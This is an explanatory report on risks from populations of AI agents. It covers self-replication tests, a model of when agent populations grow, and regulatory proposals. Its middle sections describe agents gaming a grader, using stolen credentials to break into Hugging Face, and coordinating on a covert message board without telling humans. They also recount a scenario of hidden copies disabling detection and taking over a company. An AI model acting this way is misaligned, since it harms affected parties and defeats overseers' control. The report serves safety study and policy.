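Large models are hard to move between machines and need expensive chips. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that sceptics see both as reasons to doubt that a model could spread widely. In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether smaller models could get round these limits by using cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes, which often have poor security.

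Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform the individual steps of copying themselves but struggled to complete the whole sequence. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Anthropic forecast that small models would match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

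Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that copies of a small Qwen model did better after reading notes left by earlier copies. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. An evaluator who tests only a copy without those notes could therefore underestimate what later copies can do.

Anthropic expects a replicating population to spread slowly at first, taking about a day to double. If that rate held and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 after ten days and a million after 20. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth considering but told reporters that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

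### When a population grows

A population of copies grows only if it adds members faster than it loses them. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapt a model from ecology to compare the two rates. They count an agent only when it is running and can help to add others, which excludes unused copies of the weights.

Suppose first that the agents work independently. In each period, every agent makes one attempt to add more agents, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because defenders find them or their accounts expire. With N agents, the expected change is:

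N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q, the fraction of copying attempts that succeed, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the rate at which each agent is lost and κ is the rate at which each agent tries to copy itself. The population's size, N, doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling N doubles both additions and losses. If μ is 0.2 and κ is 2, more than 10% of attempts must succeed. If only 5% succeed, the population will shrink whether it starts with ten agents or 10,000.

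Now suppose the agents pool their efforts in a single attempt each period. If it succeeds, it lets every member of the group add κ agents on average. The expected change becomes N(κp − μ), where p is the group's chance of success. If larger groups succeed more often, p rises with N and may pass the same threshold of μ/κ.

Crawley and Tanaka derive the rise in p by treating the attempt as a search through a branching set of options. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of options to examine, so the work grows exponentially with the depth of the search. They assume that each extra step solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing, and that a larger group does more useful work. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, the result is:

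p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−b)

The exponent b combines two effects: how much more useful work a larger group does, and how much that extra work improves its chances. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/b)

If μ is still 0.2 and κ is still 2, b is 0.05, and a group of ten agents succeeds 5% of the time, the critical size is 10 × (0.95/0.9)^20, or about 30.

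| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected additions per period | Expected losses per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 15% | 31 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 491 | 200 |

The agents are equally capable in every row. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

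The model requires only modest gains from teamwork. With b at 0.05, doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by about 3%. Even if returns shrink as quickly as Naam expects, which could slow AI research, a population of agents could still pass its threshold, because it needs only enough extra success for additions to exceed losses.

### Testing the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Several of the model's assumptions favour growth.

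They keep κ constant, which assumes that hardware, accounts and vulnerable machines never run short. If these resources became scarce enough to lower κ from 2 to 1, the success rate needed for growth would double to 20%, and the critical size in the example would rise from 30 to about 310. Growth that began while targets were plentiful could later stop, as it started to in the Toronto network. The population might then level off, possibly at a size large enough to do serious harm.

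They also keep μ constant, so defenders remove the same share of the population whatever its size. A large population would probably attract more attention, since it uses more electricity and leaves more traces, and one victim's warning can help others find it. But defenders with limited staff might remove a smaller share as the population grew. Doubling μ to 0.4 has the same effect on the critical size as halving κ. With 100 agents, losses of more than 31% per period would end growth. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting both κ and μ vary with population size in later versions.

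Another assumption is that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the group's size. A newly discovered flaw might work this way, because every agent could use it on a different machine, but a stolen account with a fixed spending limit could pay for only so many agents, however large the group was. If each success in the example added just 20 agents, expected losses would exceed additions at every group size, and there would be no threshold.

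The equation also describes averages, so a group that passes the critical size is not guaranteed to grow. At 30 agents, nine joint attempts in ten fail on average, and the group loses a fifth of its members each period. More than a third of the time, the first ten attempts would all fail, leaving about three agents.

Finally, larger groups may cooperate less well than the formula assumes. Pavlova and Tanaka's flag experiments found that accuracy fell once groups became too large. In an appendix to the new paper, Crawley and Tanaka examine this problem, starting from another example with a critical size of 463 agents. If a bottleneck stops extra agents from adding useful work beyond a certain point, the critical size rises to about 550. If the gains from teamwork are also slightly weaker, no population grows. If crowding instead makes very large groups less effective, only populations of between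 761 and 2,610 agents grow.

### Why small tests could mislead

In that example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to grow. A developer that tested groups of up to 16 would correctly observe that they shrink, but the same model could produce a growing population if the developer then ran 1,000 agents.

If instances make independent attempts, evaluators can calculate the risk from many of them using the success rate of one. When instances cooperate, their chance of success depends on how well a group of that size works together, so evaluators would have to measure the success rate of groups of several sizes and extrapolate.

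The available data do not allow a reliable extrapolation. OpenAI has published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to those results and got exponents between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how long the model reasoned. Using these exponents in their example gives critical sizes from about 90 to about 1,800. Each fit rests on only three group sizes, and the benchmark did not test replication. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, by comparison, had about 10,000 agents working at once.

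Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to increase group sizes gradually and measure each step, an approach they call population pacing. If a population shrinks at ten agents but grows at 100, that growth would be a new risk by this report's criterion, since it appears only in a group.

Evaluators would also need realistic values of κ and μ, which depend on the surroundings as much as on the model. If κ were no larger than μ, a population of any size could not grow, even if every attempt succeeded. A company can work towards keeping κ below μ inside its own data centres by limiting how many agents can start and by stopping unauthorised ones quickly. On the open internet, doing so would depend on the owners of millions of separate machines.

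## What agents running in parallel have done without permission

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI's technical report and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both explain in detail how the agents came to work together. The second report is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

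### From isolated tests to a shared message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret text. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw cannot be used this way, so many agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks.

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. They worked in separate virtual computers but shared an internal store of software packages. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for help and noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began leaving messages there by writing them as folder names. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

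As with repeated attempts at a task, a rare action becomes likely when enough agents run. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, at least one would do so in 1% of tests with 100 agents, but in 86% of runs with 20,000. The real chance was probably higher, because other agents in the same run had started a less popular board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it.

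The agents may also have learned in training to leave one another notes. OpenAI reports that agents in training runs began doing this in the software store in May. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the notes. But OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the July activity while agents were exchanging notes in the old store. If the model picked up the habit then, every copy had it in its weights, and erasing the notes could not remove it.

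The agents wrongly believed that the program that scored the tasks would reject the answers they already had, and most of the work on the new board aimed to deceive it. They hoped to find information about the program at Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, some only briefly. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

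Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, despite earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff had traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board and advised that the test could continue.

### What the agents did together

Some agents with identical tasks formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". The most important partnership began about ten hours after the main board appeared. Its founder met a duplicate with a much larger budget left and sent it a file of notes so it could take over without repeating the work.

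Messages between agents were often so short that an outsider could not have understood them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents understood them because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The duplicate became the group's main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to the duplicate.

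The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. Once, a file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was absent. A teammate announced a countdown, replaced the file when nobody objected, and was thanked when the absent agent returned. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier plan. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

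Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them. A lone agent would gain nothing from an experiment that ended its run, but other agents in a group could use the result. The coordinator therefore assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent announced a test that might restart its virtual computer, then never posted again. Within about ten minutes, others had warned against repeating the test. When another agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, a fellow agent pressed it to continue because the result would "save hundreds".

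Wijk and colleagues judge that the group of agents reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They say they would need more experiments to know how difficult those results were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. The agents did not find a general way to deceive the scoring program during the period studied.

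The agents did not need one, because the check they feared did not exist. They could have scored full marks with answers they worked out within hours of starting the board. They had inferred the check from the published paper about the benchmark, and having more agents make the same inference did not correct the mistake.

### Few refusals

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that vetoed the email had the same name as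 the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. One agent cited the group's behaviour as a reason to go on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Limits of the investigation

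The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They mainly studied the events of 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their findings.

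The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, covering agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the investigators could not run the internal model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

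### What one agent could have done

Much of the misconduct needed no group. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried to get onto the internet by attacking the software store, and failed. On 13 May, another agent was looking for a missing data file and used a Hugging Face credential that someone had exposed online. OpenAI describes both as the actions of single agents. Comparing them with the events of July gives a rough idea of what numbers added:

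| Step | Evidence about single agents | What other agents added in July |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a forbidden way round an impossible task | One agent did this on 8 May | Ideas and tools from earlier attempts |
| Using exposed credentials | One agent did this on 13 May | One agent's find became available to everyone on the board |
| Getting into Hugging Face's servers | One agent found the first way in | Others reproduced it, found further flaws and divided up the work |
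| Running an experiment that could end the agent's own run | An agent could do it but might never use the result | Other agents could use the result |
| Continuing work after the agent's run ends | Impossible for the agent itself | A duplicate could take over from its notes |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of a new risk by this report's criterion, because testing a single instance could not reveal what either describes. The other rows mostly describe familiar misconduct that became faster and more widespread.

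The 90% participation rate does not show that most instances of these models would join an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that the group made individual failures worse, but that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the board were 6% of them.

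In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found other sites where agents have gathered.

### An experiment with an open message board

Google DeepMind let agents communicate openly in an experiment it published in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others unsolved. According to Import AI (2026), the agents could share work through a public board, private messages, and a library that automatically published every proof the grading program accepted.

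Within an hour, agents had found a way to get false proofs accepted. The method spread through the library and private messages. Only 14% of the agents cheated, but that was enough to leave the whole group with no unsolved problems 27 minutes after the method was discovered.

Other agents then organised against the cheating. The Indian Express reports that they checked suspect proofs, warned their peers, staged boycotts, lodged formal complaints and proposed repairs to the grading program. No person prompted them. Nobody was actively monitoring the complaints channel, so the agents could identify the fault but had to rely on others to fix it.

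The DeepMind researchers conclude that developers should give agents attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without one will build their own. The events at OpenAI fit this advice, since agents there had a new board within two days of losing the old one. But the experiment did not include a group without a legitimate channel, so it cannot show that openness caused the resistance. The two cases also involved different models, and DeepMind's agents, unlike OpenAI's, had not reached the board by looking for ways to cheat.

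### Exposure matters more than numbers

Agents on an unauthorised board may already be inclined to cheat, a problem that controlled experiments can avoid. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents who worked in teams and saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem.

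Team size by itself had almost no effect on cheating. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a neighbour that cheated, 44% cheated too, compared with 2% of the rest. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

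Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. When the record showed one cheat that had not been marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to two after a second. Once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This may help explain why the objectors in DeepMind's experiment struggled, since the grading program had already accepted the false proofs and the library had published them.

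Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but they may also have copied the cheat because it showed them working code. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the effect, because 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected.

An evaluator who tested this model's instances one at a time would expect 7% of them to cheat and would badly underestimate cheating in a team. The evaluator could discover this without running thousands of agents. In many of Vaid's experiments, each agent worked alone with a record that Vaid had prepared, and the tendency to copy still appeared. How far cheating spreads in practice depends on which agents can see one another's work, which the company running them can change without retraining the model.

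### A serious warning, or agents chasing a score

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, called the incident a major warning. Six months earlier, most publicly known cases of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the grading to score well) had involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on projects that lasted longer than any one agent's run. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, this felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

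She worries that a similar group could set up hidden copies of itself inside an AI company. In August she thought leading agents would probably be able to do this within six months. The group could then disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as the company released them to its staff. If the company left more and more of its work to those models, the group could gradually gain control of the company. "More than halfway" is her impression, not a measurement. She also acknowledges that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she fears a later group would hide better, leaving no such clear warning.

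Early accounts were more reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents might not have regarded their actions as cheating, and that OpenAI said they had acted without malice while trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation partly contradicts these accounts, because many agents wrote that they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of that task.

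The investigation nevertheless somewhat supports the view that the agents were mainly pursuing a score. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned getting information about the scoring program or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and a model's written reasoning may omit the real causes of its behaviour.

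The best evidence of loyalty to the group is that some agents risked their own runs, but many of them had little to lose. Some were near the end of their budgets. Others believed the scoring program would reject anything they submitted. One of these gave up a very large remaining budget because it judged that its chances were close to zero. An agent that still expected to pass cancelled an experiment because the risk to its own task was too high.

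This does not explain everything, because agents often shared discoveries that could not improve their own scores, and they rarely left the work to others. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI trained agents to cooperate, which could have led them to treat requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI cannot simply train this behaviour away, because customers want agents that persist and work together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the break-in as days of sustained, coordinated work. The break-in was one of the events that led Gusev and Bernal Neira to try groups of agents on scientific research, where the same persistence and coordination were useful.

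The two readings call for different remedies. If the agents were pursuing a score, developers could remove much of the motive by fixing impossible tasks and unreliable grading. If the agents valued the group itself, they might keep helping it when no score was at stake, and they would have a reason to hide from staff. They seldom wrote about evading people, which fits the first reading better. Cotra's scenario does not depend on loyalty to the group, because agents that wanted high scores could also benefit from secretly controlling the systems that grade them, but they would have to pursue that aim for much longer than a few days. To help separate the readings, researchers could give agents a message board and tasks they can solve honestly, then count how many still take risks for the group.

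## What laws and proposals regulate: the model, its copies or the computing power

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two laws on advanced AI already applied to the company: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both identify the most powerful models mainly by how much computing went into training them. Neither treats a company that runs 10,000 agents differently from one that runs ten. Researchers have also proposed regulating what developers do with models before release, the chips that models run on, and the size of the groups in which agents work.

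### The models that the EU regulates

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose AI for models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and their customers. Copying a model spreads this risk because it carries the model's faults to all these businesses and customers.

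Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is also a rough guide to how many copies a developer could run, but only until the developer buys more chips or gets the model to run on less computing power.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These criteria come closest to counting copies, because they include the number of individual users and presume a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Under *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a model can fall into this category because of either its capabilities or its reach. The European Commission's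 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that less advanced models may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

However, the number of users is a poor measure of the number of instances. A firm counts as one business user whether it has one person asking a chatbot questions or runs 10,000 agents day and night. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem added no business users.

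*Recital 110* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's AI Act website, also lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention, along with chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector. A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duties. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce such risks, and the recital gives the Commission grounds to expect them to consider self-replication.

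The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the existing definitions of models and systems cover them, and that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model. An agent that does sensitive work such as screening job applicants can also count as a high-risk system, which brings further duties. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had published guidelines on five subjects, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but none on groups of agents.

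### Whether the model is the wrong unit

An essay in Social Europe objects that the AI Act examines individual models, much as financial regulators examined individual banks before the 2008 crisis. Suppose ten banks can each survive a 20% fall in the price of their mortgages, and each plans to sell if the price drops by 5%. Each bank passes a test of its own finances, but if all ten sell at once, the price might fall by 30% and ruin them all. According to the essay, agents that each comply with the rules can likewise be dangerous together, and the July incident is an example.

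The essay extends the objection to liability. Courts look for someone who acted and a harm that followed. If thousands of agents respond to one another, the responsible party could be a user, the business that deployed an agent, the model's developer or whoever designed the rewards in training. The July incident is a weak example of the liability problem, because OpenAI had trained the models, started the agents and designed the test. Courts would find it much harder to assign blame if the agents belonged to hundreds of companies.

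The objection applies more to the tests that developers run than to the Act's idea of risk. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of harm that spreads, and Recital 110 also lists the effects of interaction. The Commission could therefore, without a new law, press developers to test groups of agents. But a developer can only test groups of its own agents, and it cannot find out how they will behave among a rival's agents or how many hospitals have come to depend on the same model.

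Financial regulators faced a similar choice after 2008. They kept the rules for individual banks, then added stress tests of the whole system and extra capital requirements for banks whose failure would hurt others. Doing the same for AI would mean keeping the tests of single models and having a public body examine the whole market. Testing a single model remains the cheapest way to find a fault that every copy shares.

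### Models in use inside the company

Developers use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can, and it is unclear how far the AI Act applies at that stage. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Recital 97 also exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so lawyers can argue for or against applying the Act to internal use.

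Whether a law covers AI systems used only inside a company can depend on what it means by "deploy". In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals. They found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. Where the wording merely permits the broader reading, that reading remains an argument until a regulator or court adopts it.

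California avoided part of this uncertainty by writing separate rules for internal use. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The original text of New York's RAISE Act counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and developing the model. That exception could have covered much of the work of an AI research workforce. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

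| Law or code | Who has to comply | Internal use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the Commission | Disputed | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that choose to sign it | Risk management throughout a model's life, including development | Published in July 2025 |
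| SB 53 (California) | Companies with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Regular summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, much as in California | Similar to California's, after amendments | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) identify three gaps in the American and European rules of 2025. Some definitions are ambiguous enough for internal systems to fall outside them. Developers assess their systems at particular moments, while the systems keep changing. And regulators depend on information that only the developers have. The second gap matters most for copying. A company could assess a model in January, when it runs ten agents with few tools, and by June run 10,000 agents with access to its whole network, without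 changing the weights.

Chan and colleagues likewise find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, how quickly algorithms improve, and a breakdown of research spending, which growth models currently lack. Companies would also report who approves wider internal use of AI systems that do research, how staff supervise those systems, and any incidents. The requirements would apply to the companies whose systems are best at AI research, even if those systems are unreleased.

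Because the reliability of reports depends on the people who write them, Chan and colleagues also suggest outside evaluation before internal use, or auditors who work permanently inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants. OpenAI's staff decided in June to let the test continue despite an alert, and a quarterly summary would have come too late to affect that decision. An independent inspector with access to the alert and the power to stop the test might have prevented the break-in, but could also have made the same misjudgement.

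Chan and colleagues' most restrictive idea is to limit how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. Governments could also allow further use of AI systems as researchers only if monitoring is adequate, or prepare ways to pause particular research work in a data centre. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours, and that delays would postpone medical and other benefits. Stix and colleagues direct their recommendations to companies, including access rules for staff, a dedicated oversight board and emergency plans drawn up with governments. Companies could adopt these quickly, but could also drop them if a competitor pulled ahead.

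### Chips are easier to govern than files

A regulator who wants to limit the number of copies can try to control the hardware they run on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", as quoted in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024). A large data centre is hard to hide, its owner can refuse a customer, and an inspector can count the chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments can also control supply.

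A file of weights has none of these properties. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, and the second copy can be stored unnoticed on an ordinary disk. An inspector who finds one copy learns nothing about how many others exist.

Governments mostly use computing power to identify dangerous models. Toby Ord's work on inference suggests that this method is less reliable when developers use more computing power to run a model. By his rule of thumb, ten times the inference improves a model about as much as five times the training. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, half the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and run it with ten times the usual inference. It would then perform about as well as a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is 2.5 times the threshold. OpenAI announced o1, the model that drew attention to increasing inference, about six weeks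 after the AI Act entered into force.

The threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ calculations would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ two years later. If the computing needed halved every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues forecast, it would take only 2.5 × 10²³. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but a much lower threshold would also cover many harmless models.

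If ability depends increasingly on inference, limits on running models become more useful. A company would need chips for as long as it used the extra ability, so a regulator could intervene after training. The limit could be a cap on calculations per second. In the earlier example, each instance needed 2 × 10¹² calculations per second, so a cap of 2 × 10¹⁶ would allow 10,000 instances. If better software halved the calculations each instance needed, the same cap would allow 20,000. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap as software improved to hold the number of agents steady.

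Ord also points out that training works best in one enormous data centre, while developers can spread inference over many smaller ones, so monitoring only the largest sites would miss some of it. A rule about running models also has to distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, since the same chips might serve an unauthorised swarm or a hospital. Telling them apart requires someone to look at what customers are doing, which intrudes on their privacy.

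Kembery argues that this approach assumes powerful AI will stay large and expensive. He expects more small, hidden and open-weight models, and more training and running of models on scattered hardware. He therefore suggests also governing access to algorithms and data, and paying more attention to information security. Anthropic's later tests of replication on cheap devices such as TV boxes fit the concern he raised in his July 2024 dissertation. Control of data centres can restrain a company that wants millions of agents, but it offers much less protection against a few hundred copies on other people's machines.

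### Copies that nobody can recall

The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer can easily comply if the weights exist only on its own servers. If it has published them, it can take down its download page, but people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them. They can also remove safeguards, and Recital 110 lists this possibility among the factors that influence systemic risk.

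Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months on average (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability and open models follow at that pace, restrictions on the closed model give society about four months to prepare, though the gap for a particular ability may be longer or shorter.

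There are still good reasons to publish weights. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and a small company or hospital can run one to look for flaws in its own software. Publication also prevents a few companies from deciding who may use advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues for this reason that many parties should keep access to the most advanced systems. But people can have access without having the weights, since a company can let millions of them use a model over the internet and still be able to correct it.

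The case for openness depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues note that AI can speed up both attack and defence in computing, where patches, like attacks, are software. A biological virus spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Wide access to a model that finds software flaws could therefore help defenders as much as attackers, if the defenders install their patches, but it would be much harder to justify for a model that can design pathogens.

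Theft also creates copies that can't be recalled, but without anyone having weighed these considerations. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model and describes five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. This conflicts with copying a model to serve more customers, because every group of chips that serves them needs access to the weights.

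Developers can also use the size of the file to slow theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company's network allows only one megabyte a second of unexplained outgoing traffic, a thief needs more than 11 days to send the file out. This gives staff time to notice, although an insider who carries out a copy on a disk avoids the limit.

The rules on reporting stolen model weights differ. Companies that sign the EU code of practice promise to report serious security breaches within five days, including any in which a model copies its own weights out. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief could have made any number of copies.

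Ord thinks stolen and published weights become less valuable as computing power shifts from training to inference, because anyone who has the weights must still pay to run them. This makes a thief who wants to compete with OpenAI for customers less of a worry, but a criminal who needs a few dozen agents for one attack could still afford to run them.

### Limits on the population

Crawley and Tanaka's population pacing is one of the few proposals that directly concern how many agents run together. A developer would test progressively larger groups of agents and keep its deployments below the size at which it estimates that a population of agents would start to grow. It would repeat this process for every new generation of models, because a more capable model could reach the threshold with fewer agents. Outsiders would be able to inspect the results.

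One obstacle is that testing 10,000 agents on hard problems can cost millions of dollars in computing. Legislators would also have to define the unit they were counting. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controlling agent and its internal subagents as a single unit if they act as one system. That definition works in a theory, but under a legal limit of 1,000 units, a company could run 1,000 controllers with 100 subagents each, or 101,000 agents in all. A limit on computing power would be harder to evade in this way. Neither kind of limit would stop a criminal, so population pacing is mainly a safeguard against accidents at companies that comply.

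Separate customers who rely on similar models form another kind of population. Ross and colleagues observe that standard tests of individual models do not measure how closely the models' decisions move together. A financial regulator could adapt their method as an audit, giving every bank's trading system the same several hundred market scenarios and measuring how much more the systems' decisions coincided than the facts justified. Only a regulator could require all the banks to take part. The audit would also have to include the information sources the systems share, because the worst results in Ross and colleagues' simulations came when every trader read the same false commentary.

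Insurers have their own reasons to limit shared failures. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer will pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, its annual payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, but if one fault in a shared model causes every claim, it will owe $1 billion once a century on average.

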